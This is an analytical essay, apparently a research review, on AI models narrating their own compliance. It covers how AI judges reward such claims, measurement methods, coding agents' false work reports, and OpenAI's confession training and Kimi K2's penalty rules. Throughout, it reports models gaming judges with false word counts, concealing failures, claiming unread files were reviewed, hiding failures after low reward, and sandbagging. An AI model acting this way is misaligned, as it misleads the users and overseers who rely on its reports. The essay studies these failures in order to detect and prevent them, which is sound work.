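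A simpler monitor read three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, including the model's reasoning but not the scores. It raised no alert in any of the three health runs. On instruction following, it placed the onset of self-praise at step 332, 146 steps too early. This error may be smaller than it looks, since some self-praise appeared before it became common. The monitor read only 48 answers in each run, so its poor results are weak evidence against reading a model's reasoning in general.

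The agent did well when it sampled the whole run, chose a suspicious habit, measured how common the habit was at intermediate steps, and then searched the period when it was rising. In one unsuccessful attempt, with a different model, the agent compared little more than the first and last steps. It correctly reported reward hacking but dated the favoured words to step 631, the end of the run, although they had taken hold at step 116. The agent is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because a developer who already suspects compliance narration could search for typical phrases instead, which would take less compute.

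When the agent ran on another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, it dated the onset of self-praise on health questions to within one step but mislabelled the habit as a "format template". A developer who accepted that label might have penalised the formatting and kept rewarding the praise. Each of these runs had only one deliberately added bias, and the researchers leave the harder case of a judge with several biases at once to future work.

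## Measuring how often models narrate and what evaluators pay for it

Measuring how often models narrate their compliance requires a separate test, because the usual tests of instruction following don't record it. IFEval, the program-checked benchmark from the RIFL study, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The score depends only on whether the answer meets those constraints.

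*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) prints two IFEval answers that falsely claim to have followed their instructions. One prompt asked for two poems about dyed hair, with at least 300 words in all. The small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 247 words and ended with "(Word count: 300)". Another prompt asked for a way to assess a new employee, using the letter "i" fewer than six times. Qwen3-4B used it 69 times and ended with "Total 'i' count: 5 (under 6)". IFEval correctly fails both answers, but it would also fail them without the false counts. As with the kettle description, narration doesn't change the score.

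Human graders may get equally narrow instructions. The guidelines in *IF-CRITIC* (2025), a paper on automatic evaluation of instruction following, tell annotators to "focus exclusively on the constraints within the given checklist". That probably makes their labels more consistent, but the checklist doesn't cover lines that nobody asked for.

A developer could add "do not comment on your compliance" to every prompt and also check whether the model obeys. This would measure whether a model stops narrating when told to, not how often it narrates unprompted. It might also be easy to train a model to pass this check. Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models overfit to the small set of constraints that benchmarks test, so a model could learn to obey the instruction and still narrate whenever it was missing.

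### Three numbers from a thousand answers

A direct measurement needs three quantities:

narration rate = answers with narration / all answers

false share = answers with false narration / answers with narration

deletion difference = J(answer) − J(answer with its narration removed)

J is an evaluator's score. The deletion test takes J for an answer with its narration and subtracts J for the same answer without it. A positive difference means the narration raised the score.

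In an invented example, a developer collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts with constraints. Of the 1,000 answers, 180 contain narration, a narration rate of 18%. The narration is false in 45 of those 180, a false share of 25%. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points for the narration rate and 6.3 for the false share. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the real margins are wider.

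Whether narration is a good or a bad sign depends on how often the other answers fail, as well as on the false share. If 150 of the 1,000 answers break a constraint and every piece of narration is a blanket claim of success, then the model narrates after 45 of its 150 failures (30%) and 135 of its 850 successes (16%). Among the narrated answers, 75% meet their constraints, compared with 87% of the plain ones. A reader who sees "all of your instructions have been followed" should therefore trust this model's answer less than she did before.

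The developer then gives the narrated answers to an AI judge in three versions.

| Narrated answers | As written | Narration removed | Padding in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 with true narration | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 45 with false narration | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The deletion difference is 0.01 for true narration and 0.20 for false narration. It makes sense to report the two groups separately because the average over all 180 answers, about 0.06, would hide the larger effect of false claims. Padding with a neutral sentence of the same length accounts for 0.03 of the difference for false narration, which leaves 0.17 for the claim itself.

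A careful judge should usually give an answer about the same score with or without the narration. When the narration itself breaks a constraint, as "I have not mentioned the divorce" does if the instruction was not to mention it, the answer should score higher without that line, because removing it repairs the answer.

Removing narration takes some judgement. The opening "Here are five number jokes that meet your requirements" should become "Here are five number jokes", since deleting the whole sentence would also remove an ordinary introduction. An honest admission of failure should stay.

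### Controls

The padding matters because AI judges respond strongly to length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a text's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Those ratings measured verbosity rather than quality, but a judge that tracks length so closely could easily react to losing a sentence, whatever the sentence said. The padding must also not break a constraint. If the kettle description is limited to sixty words, a replacement sentence that pushes it over tests the judge's response to the limit.

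Some of the prompts should ask for a report, for example by ending with "and explain how you met each requirement". The replies don't count towards the narration rate, but the detector should flag nearly all of them. If it misses certain wordings there, it will miss them elsewhere. Prompts without constraints test for false positives, since the detector should flag almost nothing in the answers.

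The gap between 75% and 87% in the example also needs a control for prompt difficulty. A prompt with eight numbered constraints is hard to satisfy and may make narration more likely, so narrated answers could fail more often simply because they come from harder prompts. The developer collected ten answers to each prompt in order to compare narrated and plain answers to the same prompt.

Somebody also has to decide whether each claim is true, and the choice of judge can change the result a great deal. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models revise research proposals that came with hard constraints, such as a budget. During the conversations, the models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy on average, yet many of the final proposals stretched or broke them. For GPT-5.4 this happened in 7.9% of the runs under pressure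 to improve the proposal when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and in 42.1% when GPT-5.4 itself was. (So an accurate restatement of the constraints is poor evidence that an answer keeps them.)

Of 486 constraint checks, human raters marked 61 as stretched or violated, while the AI judge marked 26. Kruthof had removed each proposal's closing self-check before the human raters read it. If the AI judge did read the self-checks, they may explain part of the gap, though ordinary leniency could also explain it. An estimate of the share of compliance claims that are false could therefore be much too low if it relies on one AI judge, and programs are safer for checking anything they can count.

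Finally, people need to check the detector. Suppose it catches a share s of the answers that really contain narration and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. The true rate is then

(flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

With s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, a flagged rate of 18% implies a true rate of about 15%. About 42 of the 180 flagged answers would be false alarms, and including them would distort both the false share and the deletion test.

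Simple agreement with human labels can make a bad detector look good. In the example, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect human reader on 82% of the answers, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. Similarly, in Kruthof's study, simple programs and an AI judge agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 checks but had a kappa of only 0.16, presumably because nearly all the verdicts were passes.

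The human check should also rely on answers that were not used to tune the detector. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned an AI judge on 15 directories of code until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time.

### Do AI judges pay for claims?

Nobody appears to have published a full deletion test on chat answers. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded science answers, they changed the judge's instructions but not the answers. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had AI judges read records of simulated customer-service agents handling tasks such as flight changes and refunds, and decide whether each task had been completed. In one condition, Advani removed the agent's closing message.

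The results are AUROC values, which here give the probability that a judge rates a task the agent falsely claimed to have completed as more likely to be a failure than a task it really completed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Judge | With closing message | Without closing message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 |
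| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |

Four of the five judges did slightly better without the message, but none did well. With roughly a hundred records of each kind, most of these differences could be due to chance. AUROC also measures how well a judge ranks the two groups, not how much its scores change when the message is deleted. If a judge added 0.2 to the score of every record that ended with a claim of success, true or false, its ranking of the two groups would barely change.

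Advani argues that judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. Three of the judges rated records with such language as more complete than records in which the agent admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these are different records, and admissions of failure are usually true, so judges have good reason to believe them. The judges also ranked the confident failures above the admitted ones when Advani removed the closing message, and even when he removed everything the agent had written, so something else in the records must contribute.

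A smaller test in the same study, which Advani calls preliminary, is better evidence. Advani took failed tasks in which the agent had admitted failure and rewrote the closing message as a confident claim of completion. This changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases. The work was identical in both versions, so the new message must have caused the change. But the rewriting both removed an honest admission and added a false claim, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

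Other studies show that added text can raise scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found that all 14 AI judges they tested were susceptible to persuasive text, which raised scores for wrong mathematical solutions by up to 8% on average. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that gave higher scores to text containing certain keywords. A program that automatically improved prompts began to open every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords, which raised the score but added nothing to the explanation.

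*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which evaluators rewarded narration and cases in which they didn't. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learning to predict the output of software tools started inserting assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from the judge went up, but its accuracy didn't. In a test with a GPT-4 judge, however, a fixed persuasive response that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

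These results are consistent with each other if a claim raises scores mainly when it accompanies a plausible answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) provides similar evidence. Adding an ordinary plausible explanation shifted judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did, even though the picture, question and answer were unchanged, and the controls suggested that support for the particular answer mattered. If so, "I avoided superlatives" may raise scores more than "this is an excellent description", because it addresses a specific criterion. A deletion test could check this by removing specific and general claims separately.

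An agent's claim of compliance might raise its score by making the judge check less. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could inspect an agent's files. Without any outside message, the judge examined the real data tables, which had 300,024 and 240,124 rows, found that the agent had analysed an invented table of 12 rows, and scored the work at 25. When it received an outside message that the work was complete, it stopped at the 12-row table, noted that the data looked like a sample, called this a minor concern and gave a score of 95. This is a single example, and the message didn't come from the agent, so it wasn't narration. But a judge that accepts an agent's claim that "all requirements are met" could skip the same checks.

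Reading a judge's explanations cannot replace the deletion test. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) swapped irrelevant cues, such as a text's source or its author's age, and found that judges' verdicts often changed but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Similarly, a judge that gave a description credit for saying "I avoided superlatives" might write only that the description contains no superlatives.

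### Which judging errors could reward narration

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what AI judges wrongly give credit for during training. They used a panel of three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an F1 score of about 0.80 against the verdicts of medical and science experts, which is in the range of agreement between human experts on similar tasks.

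When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the model's reward kept rising while its score from the panel levelled off. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, confirmed that the later gains weren't real. The medical model's score there rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, its score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

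The stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On science questions, the panel rejected between 19% and 28% of the criteria that this judge had newly credited, while the share for GPT-4o-mini rose from 63% to 75%. The problem also appeared in larger models, which matters because so much of the evidence on narration comes from small ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of wrong credits rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with 7 billion.

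Most of the wrong credits come from four types of error, and narration could plausibly encourage any of them. The kettle examples below are invented.

| What the judge does | Share of wrong credits | Narration that might encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a criterion that has several | 32.9% | The answer gives the capacity but not the boiling time, then says "all specifications are included". |
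| Checks only that the answer touches on the topic | 21.1% | "Safety is covered" mentions safety without giving any advice. |
| Infers something the answer never states | 17.9% | "The guarantee terms are clear" suggests that the terms appear somewhere. |
| Accepts a statement without its required reason | 16.6% | "The choice of steel is justified" replaces the justification. |

Mahmoud and colleagues mention the self-evaluations in the RIFL study as an early sign of reward hacking, but they don't count them in their own models' answers. Where a judge wrongly credited a criterion, researchers could delete the answer's claim to have met it and have the judge grade the answer again. If the judge still passed the answer, the claim wasn't the cause. Repeating this for every wrongly credited criterion would show how many depended on a claim.

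Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it has. In the medical run with the stronger judge, graders without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. They marked the trained model down most for conciseness, by 2.9 points on a seven-point scale. Criteria that required some content to be absent made up only 5% of the rubrics' weight, and answers met them less often, with the rate falling from 59.4% to 53.0%. Training of this kind does little to reward a model for leaving anything out, including remarks about its own compliance.

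Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't rely on a judge, which a claim of compliance could fool. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is absent. This gap shrinks as the model actually learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores stopped improving. A stalled gap shows only that training has gone wrong, so the developer would still have to count narration to know whether it was involved.

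### Human raters

A deletion test with human raters should use separate groups for the two versions, because a rater who has just read an answer will recognise it when it comes back without its last line. Each version also needs many ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, a set of human ratings, received scores across the entire scale. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.25, a developer would need about 400 independent ratings of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between their averages.

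Published work doesn't seem to include such a test for compliance narration. The best-known related study is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model against a reward model that has learned to predict people's preferences. Wen and colleagues tested it on questions about long stories and on programming problems, and reported that models became better at convincing human evaluators without becoming better at the tasks.

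Later work casts doubt on part of that result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't work out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Chandna and colleagues then reran one version of the experiment with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

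The missing text may have been only part of the problem. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it remains unclear how much models trained under the corrected conditions would mislead people. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows.

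The rerun suggests that a test of narration on people should vary how easily they can check the claim. A rater who can read a forty-word kettle description in seconds probably gives little credit for "I avoided superlatives". Raters might give much more credit for "I checked every figure against the manufacturer's data sheet" if they don't have the data sheet.

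## Compliance reports that are wanted: coding agents and OpenAI's confessions

A rater without the manufacturer's data sheet is in much the same position as someone using a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Suppose the owner of the kettle shop asks an agent to add a delivery calculator to her website and tells it not to touch the customer database. She can test the calculator with a few postcodes, but she can't see whether the database has changed. If the agent altered a table by mistake and doesn't mention it, she may find out weeks later from an angry customer.

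Coding agents provide the best argument for reporting compliance. The statement "I did not change the database" would tell the user something new, unlike "I avoided superlatives". An agent also has to comment on its own work to report a failure.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied this kind of silence. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something was wrong, such as a file-reading tool that returned errors or a document that didn't exist. They count a case as deception when

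Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, τ is the full record of what it did, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the report looks like success and the record shows failure, so an agent can meet the definition without telling an outright lie. With the file-reading tool disabled, Kimi K2 answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 did best, at 27.5%. Both models have newer successors.

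Agents concealed failures more often when the task demanded a strict output format. Trying to stop narration by asking for "the answer and nothing else" is therefore risky, because it also removes the place where an agent could admit a failure, such as never having opened a file.

### The closing summary and the code comment

Coding agents usually end a job with a summary for the person who requested it. Suppose the shop owner wants an old discount-code box removed from her checkout page. A useful summary would tell her what changed, what the agent checked and what still needs attention: "I removed the box from the checkout page and ran the 40 tests. Two fail, both in the invoice module, which I did not change."

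The agent may also leave a comment in the code, a note that the computer ignores and that programmers read when they work on the file. "Removed as requested" is a poor comment. A programmer who opens the file in two years won't know what the agent removed, who requested it or whether it still matters. The agent wrote the comment for the shop owner, who will probably never read the code. Like the line under the birthday toast, it reaches people who never saw the instruction, and it stays until somebody deletes it. Programmers also keep a history of changes, which already records the removal and its date.

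Google and Anthropic have both written rules against such comments. In June 2025 Willison quoted Google's instructions to its coding agent, Gemini CLI: "NEVER talk to the user or describe your changes through comments". In the same instructions, Google told the agent to use comments to explain why the code does something, and not to summarise its changes unless asked.

*Doing Tasks*, an unofficial copy of instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code, includes a rule against leaving "// removed" where code used to be. Another passage, apparently for Anthropic's own staff, prohibits comments that mention the current task or fix. Such remarks belong in the description of a proposed change, and they go out of date as the code develops. Anthropic has since cut most of the product's prompt, so the rules may no longer apply. Anthropic probably wrote them because its agents had been leaving such comments,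 though neither set of instructions gives a rate.

The Claude rule seems better because it moves the information to where the right people will look for it. Google's default suits a programmer who watches every step, but it would leave the shop owner with no account of what happened during lunch.

### When the summary is wrong

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the agents' own records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. "Unfaithful" includes claims that go beyond what the records establish, so some of these claims may have happened to be true.

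They also sorted, by type of error, 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. Only 13% misreported something the agent had observed, such as a count or a test result, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the developer wanted had not been delivered. Another reported a service "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

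In both cases the agent had done real work and then concluded too much from it. A reader is therefore safer with "225 tests passed, and I uploaded the branch to the main project" than with "Done", because a colleague could see from the longer report that the branch went to the wrong place. The 69% is probably too high for reports in general, since developers notice a broken feature more readily than a miscount. Fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took under six minutes.

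In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents followed a simple but tedious instruction to review every file. They tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on jobs ranging from a security audit to checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. They also planted defects for the agents to find.

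| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

If every agent that opened all the files had also claimed to have done so, there would be 775 claims of a full review, and 366 of them, or 47%, would be true. A reader who already knew that about a third of these reviews were complete could therefore be at most 47% confident, after reading such a claim, that the review was complete. When an agent admitted skipping files, its readers knew that someone still had to check them. The agents that made these admissions missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hardest to find.

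The results for individual models show why a test should count silence as well as false claims. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, by far the lowest share, but it didn't mention the gap in another 66% and admitted it in just 24%. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59% of its incomplete runs but admitted the gap in the other 41%, the highest share of the twelve models. A developer who penalised only false claims might get a model that behaves more like Grok. When the researchers required agents to delegate part of the work to other agents, explicit false claims became less common overall, but each model still failed to disclose the gap in between 83% and 100% of its incomplete reviews.

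The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, so these statements were not compliance narration. Asking for a report evidently doesn't ensure that it is honest. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates aren't necessarily typical of agents' work.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents on programming tasks, is more reassuring. Its author could trace the actions of two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and in all 288 steps the agent had run the tests before its final message. None of the four agents marked a test to be skipped. The study did confirm a few over-claims. In one, it counted Codex CLI's message as claiming completion, although the agent also reported there that its own tests had failed because a software package was missing.

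Effort may explain the difference. Running a test suite takes one command, whereas reading a large folder takes many steps, and claiming to have read it takes one sentence. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward appearing to finish a task, which would matter most on tedious jobs, but they didn't test this.

A badly designed compliance report can hide a shortcut. In the forum post *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a developer describes repeatedly ordering Claude to reread a file of coding rules and then write exactly "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude opened the file each time but limited how much it loaded. On seven occasions it loaded 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, where 30 lines was about a fifth of the file. The shortcuts apparently began after the order arrived twice in quick succession, when a second full reading would have been pointless.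 Some commenters objected to calling this misalignment, partly because the order gave no reason for the rereading.

A single anecdote can't show how common this is. But the developer had dictated the sentence, so Claude would write the same words whether it had read 5 lines or the whole file. If the developer had told Claude to state which lines it had read, it would have been obvious the first time Claude read only part of the file.

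### A report with its own reward

An agent has an incentive to hide a failure if admitting it lowers the reward. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. A model was given a checklist it could not finish, and at first it honestly reported that items were incomplete. The researchers then showed it the low reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better. On the next attempt it claimed that everything was done. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, the model had already trained on two tasks that reward gaming, and only a false report could earn a high score. Still, the model's first report was honest, and it received a low reward for it.

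OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. The model first answers the user as usual. A system message then asks for a confession, a separate report in which the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, including implicit ones, assesses whether it followed each, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. The answer is scored separately, and each score is used to train only the output it grades, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got for cheating and can get more by admitting it.

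In the kettle example, "I avoided superlatives" pays because the same judge reads the line and scores the description. In a confession, the claim can't raise the description's score. If the description contains the word "finest", the model can simply quote it and mark the instruction as broken. In Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, members of the team put the argument in terms of probabilities. Let h be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and f the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty pays whenever

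h > f

so the judge doesn't have to be perfect. A judge that half of all false denials would fool still rewards honesty if it accepts more than half of the honest confessions. The condition is easiest to meet for blatant cheating, since the model can point to the evidence and the judge has only one thing to verify.

OpenAI tested this with a weak judge on tasks that set a word count for each sentence. One user wanted a letter from a chef who tries a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. These labels are a minimal form of compliance narration, and OpenAI interprets them as an attempt to trick the grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had broken the word-count instruction and mentioned the labels.

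During training, the judge became worse at noticing answers that broke the word limits, because the model was learning to fool it. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every violation. The experiment had no control run in which the model learned the trick without confession training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

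The example also shows the limits of the method. Rewarding the confession separately removes the model's motive to advertise its compliance there, but the motive remains in the answer, where a label such as "(12)" still earns credit from a judge that can't count. The letter's reader gets the false labels either way, and the confession helps her only if somebody requests it and acts on it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it".

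### How often the model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination, cheating and broken instructions. Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess, so the share of failures it concealed or overlooked depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

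*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 tests. Across five tests of hallucination, the results were:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The four figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary doesn't account for the rest. The model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, since 39.2 / (39.2 + 2.9) = 0.93. It also confessed to hallucinating in about 21% of the answers that contained no hallucination. That rate is acceptable for a developer who wants to find faults during training, but a shop owner who received false alarms about one in five sound answers would soon stop reading the confessions.

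In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When the model had behaved badly, training made it less likely to write that it was unsure and more likely to name the instruction it had broken. Part of this gain may reflect more careful checking rather than greater honesty.

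A test of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, had the opposite result. The model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its release. After training, it more often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay under the limit. Most of these cases were borderline. But the shop owner would also want to know about motives, which are harder to verify than a word count.

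### Where the reasoning could fail

The argument depends on h being greater than f, and for a subtle fault it may not be. Suppose the coding agent altered the customer database in a way that takes a page to explain. The judge might accept "fully complied" 95% of the time because nothing looks wrong, but accept the honest explanation only 90% of the time because it is hard to follow. Denial would then be rewarded more often than honesty. The model could also confess to several trivial faults and leave out the serious one, and the confession would look complete to a judge that had missed it. Training provides no certain record of whether the model complied, so the judge can't catch such omissions by checking against one.

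Confessions and answers are rewarded separately, but *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. A habit of sounding compliant could also spread from the answers to the confessions. *Split Personality Training* puts its honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer, so training the reporter can't alter the answer.

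Developers also have to avoid using confessions to decide which version of a model to release or which answers to keep as training examples. Otherwise, a version that confessed less would do better, and the incentive to hide failures would return even though the two rewards were still separate.

A confession has a fixed structure, and Barak and colleagues note that it may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which a model's reasoning sometimes reveals. In some of their tests, a monitor worked better reading the model's reasoning than reading its confession, although several of those tests measured the influence of a hint or bias rather than misconduct. They see confessions and reasoning as complementary.

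### Can a model tell whether it complied?

OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instruction was ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. If so, the main obstacle to a good report is the model's limited ability to judge its own answer.

*Do LLMs Know Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, an early Apple study by Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues that first appeared in 2024, looked for that knowledge inside models. It found a direction in a model's internal representation of the prompt that predicted whether the response would comply. Shifting the representation along this direction made the model follow instructions more often than random shifts did, without making its responses worse. The direction also predicted compliance on new tasks but not on new types of instruction, and it reflected how the prompt was phrased more than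 how hard the instruction was.

That makes it an unlikely basis for a compliance report. A signal in the prompt exists before the answer does, so it can help to predict a failure but can't show that the word "finest" slipped into the second sentence. A model also may not be able to put such a signal into words. In Camassa and Shiller's study two years later, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow an instruction far less often than it did, which suggests that models often can't.

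*Split Personality Training* cites more encouraging studies in which models' reports about themselves tracked their internal states. Barak and colleagues suggest that a confessing model may have an advantage over an outside monitor because it can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They proposed testing this by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's, but had not done so by January 2026.

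A model can report much of what a user wants to know without introspection. For example, it can count the words in a sentence it has already written. In the file reviews, the agent's list of actions showed which files it had opened, so a false claim of a full review contradicted information the agent already had.

An outside checker can use the same records. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, using GPT-6 Astra. It reads the agent's report, picks out the claims that can be checked and looks for evidence in the record of the work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in a sample of real reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team defined the types of false claim, labelled the reports and built the detector,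 which may make its results look better than they would elsewhere. But this kind of checking doesn't depend on the agent confessing, so it is probably safer wherever a record exists.

### Three questions to ask of a report

A reader can tell a useful report from an advertisement by asking whether anyone wanted it, whether it includes something she can't see for herself, and whether the model would have reported a failure.

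| Text | Did anyone ask for it? | Does it add something the reader can't see? | Would it have admitted a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I avoided superlatives", below the kettle description | No | No | Probably not |
| "Removed as requested", in the code | No | No | Probably not |
| "(12)", after a sentence in the chef's letter | No | No, she can count | No |
| "I reread CLAUDE2.md" | Yes | Yes | No, the wording was fixed |
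| "I ran the 40 tests. Two fail" | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| A confession | Yes | Often | Usually |

The request can be implicit, since anyone who delegates an hour's work expects some account of it. An unrequested report can also be worth reading if it does well on the other two questions, as when an agent mentions a change to the database. The last question matters most, because a report that would have read the same after a failure is no evidence of success, even if someone requested it.

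It is also the hardest to answer from a single report. The shop owner can check whether the agent has ever reported a failure, or she can give it a small task that can't succeed, such as summarising a supplier's price list that isn't in the folder. If it replies with prices and doesn't mention that the list is missing, she should check the database herself.

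## Kimi K2's rule against self-justification and other ways to discourage narration

Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 with a rule that penalises any sentence or clause explaining why an answer is good or "how it successfully fulfilled the user's request", according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). This description fits compliance narration almost exactly. The kettle line "I avoided superlatives" breaks the rule even when it is true.

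The rule comes from the part of training that covered creative writing and open questions, where no program can check the result. Kimi K2 wrote several answers to a prompt, then compared them in pairs and ranked them against several rubrics. Three core rubrics reward clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone. Two prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop reward hacking. One forbids opening compliments such as "Good question!", and the other is the rule against self-justification. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

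A narrow rule can have a large effect when answers are ranked against each other. If two kettle descriptions are equally good and only one has the extra line, the rule favours the other, however small the fault. But Moonshot lets the critic weigh most rubrics against its own preferences, and the critic is the same model that wrote the answers, so it may overlook faults it tends to produce. To keep the critic's judgements accurate, Moonshot continued training it with results from tasks that programs could check.

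For requests with explicit constraints, Moonshot instead used programs to check things like length, a language model to judge the rest, and a "hack-check layer" to check for answers that claimed to follow an instruction without following it. That layer covers only false claims, so a true statement like "I avoided superlatives" would pass it but would count against the answer in the critic's ranking.

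Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, far more than the models in most of the experiments on narration, and people use it as an assistant. Moonshot evidently thought narration was likely enough at that scale to justify two defences. It does not report how often the model narrated before or after adding them. It also penalised answers that exceeded a length budget, which could have reduced narration by itself.

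The developers of Rubicon, a model trained in 2025 with more than 10,000 rubrics, added a similar rule after examining how the model had exploited its rubrics. Its methods included flattering the user and praising its own answers, and the new "defence rubrics" penalised this. Like Meta's two added criteria, they address only habits that someone has already noticed.

### Confident answers and missing caveats

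Moonshot admits that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident when the matter is uncertain. It says this is because the core rubrics reward a single, definite answer when the user asks for a choice, and the prescriptive rules prohibit self-assessments, disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot says such phrases can express real humility but often lose marks as uninformative or performative.

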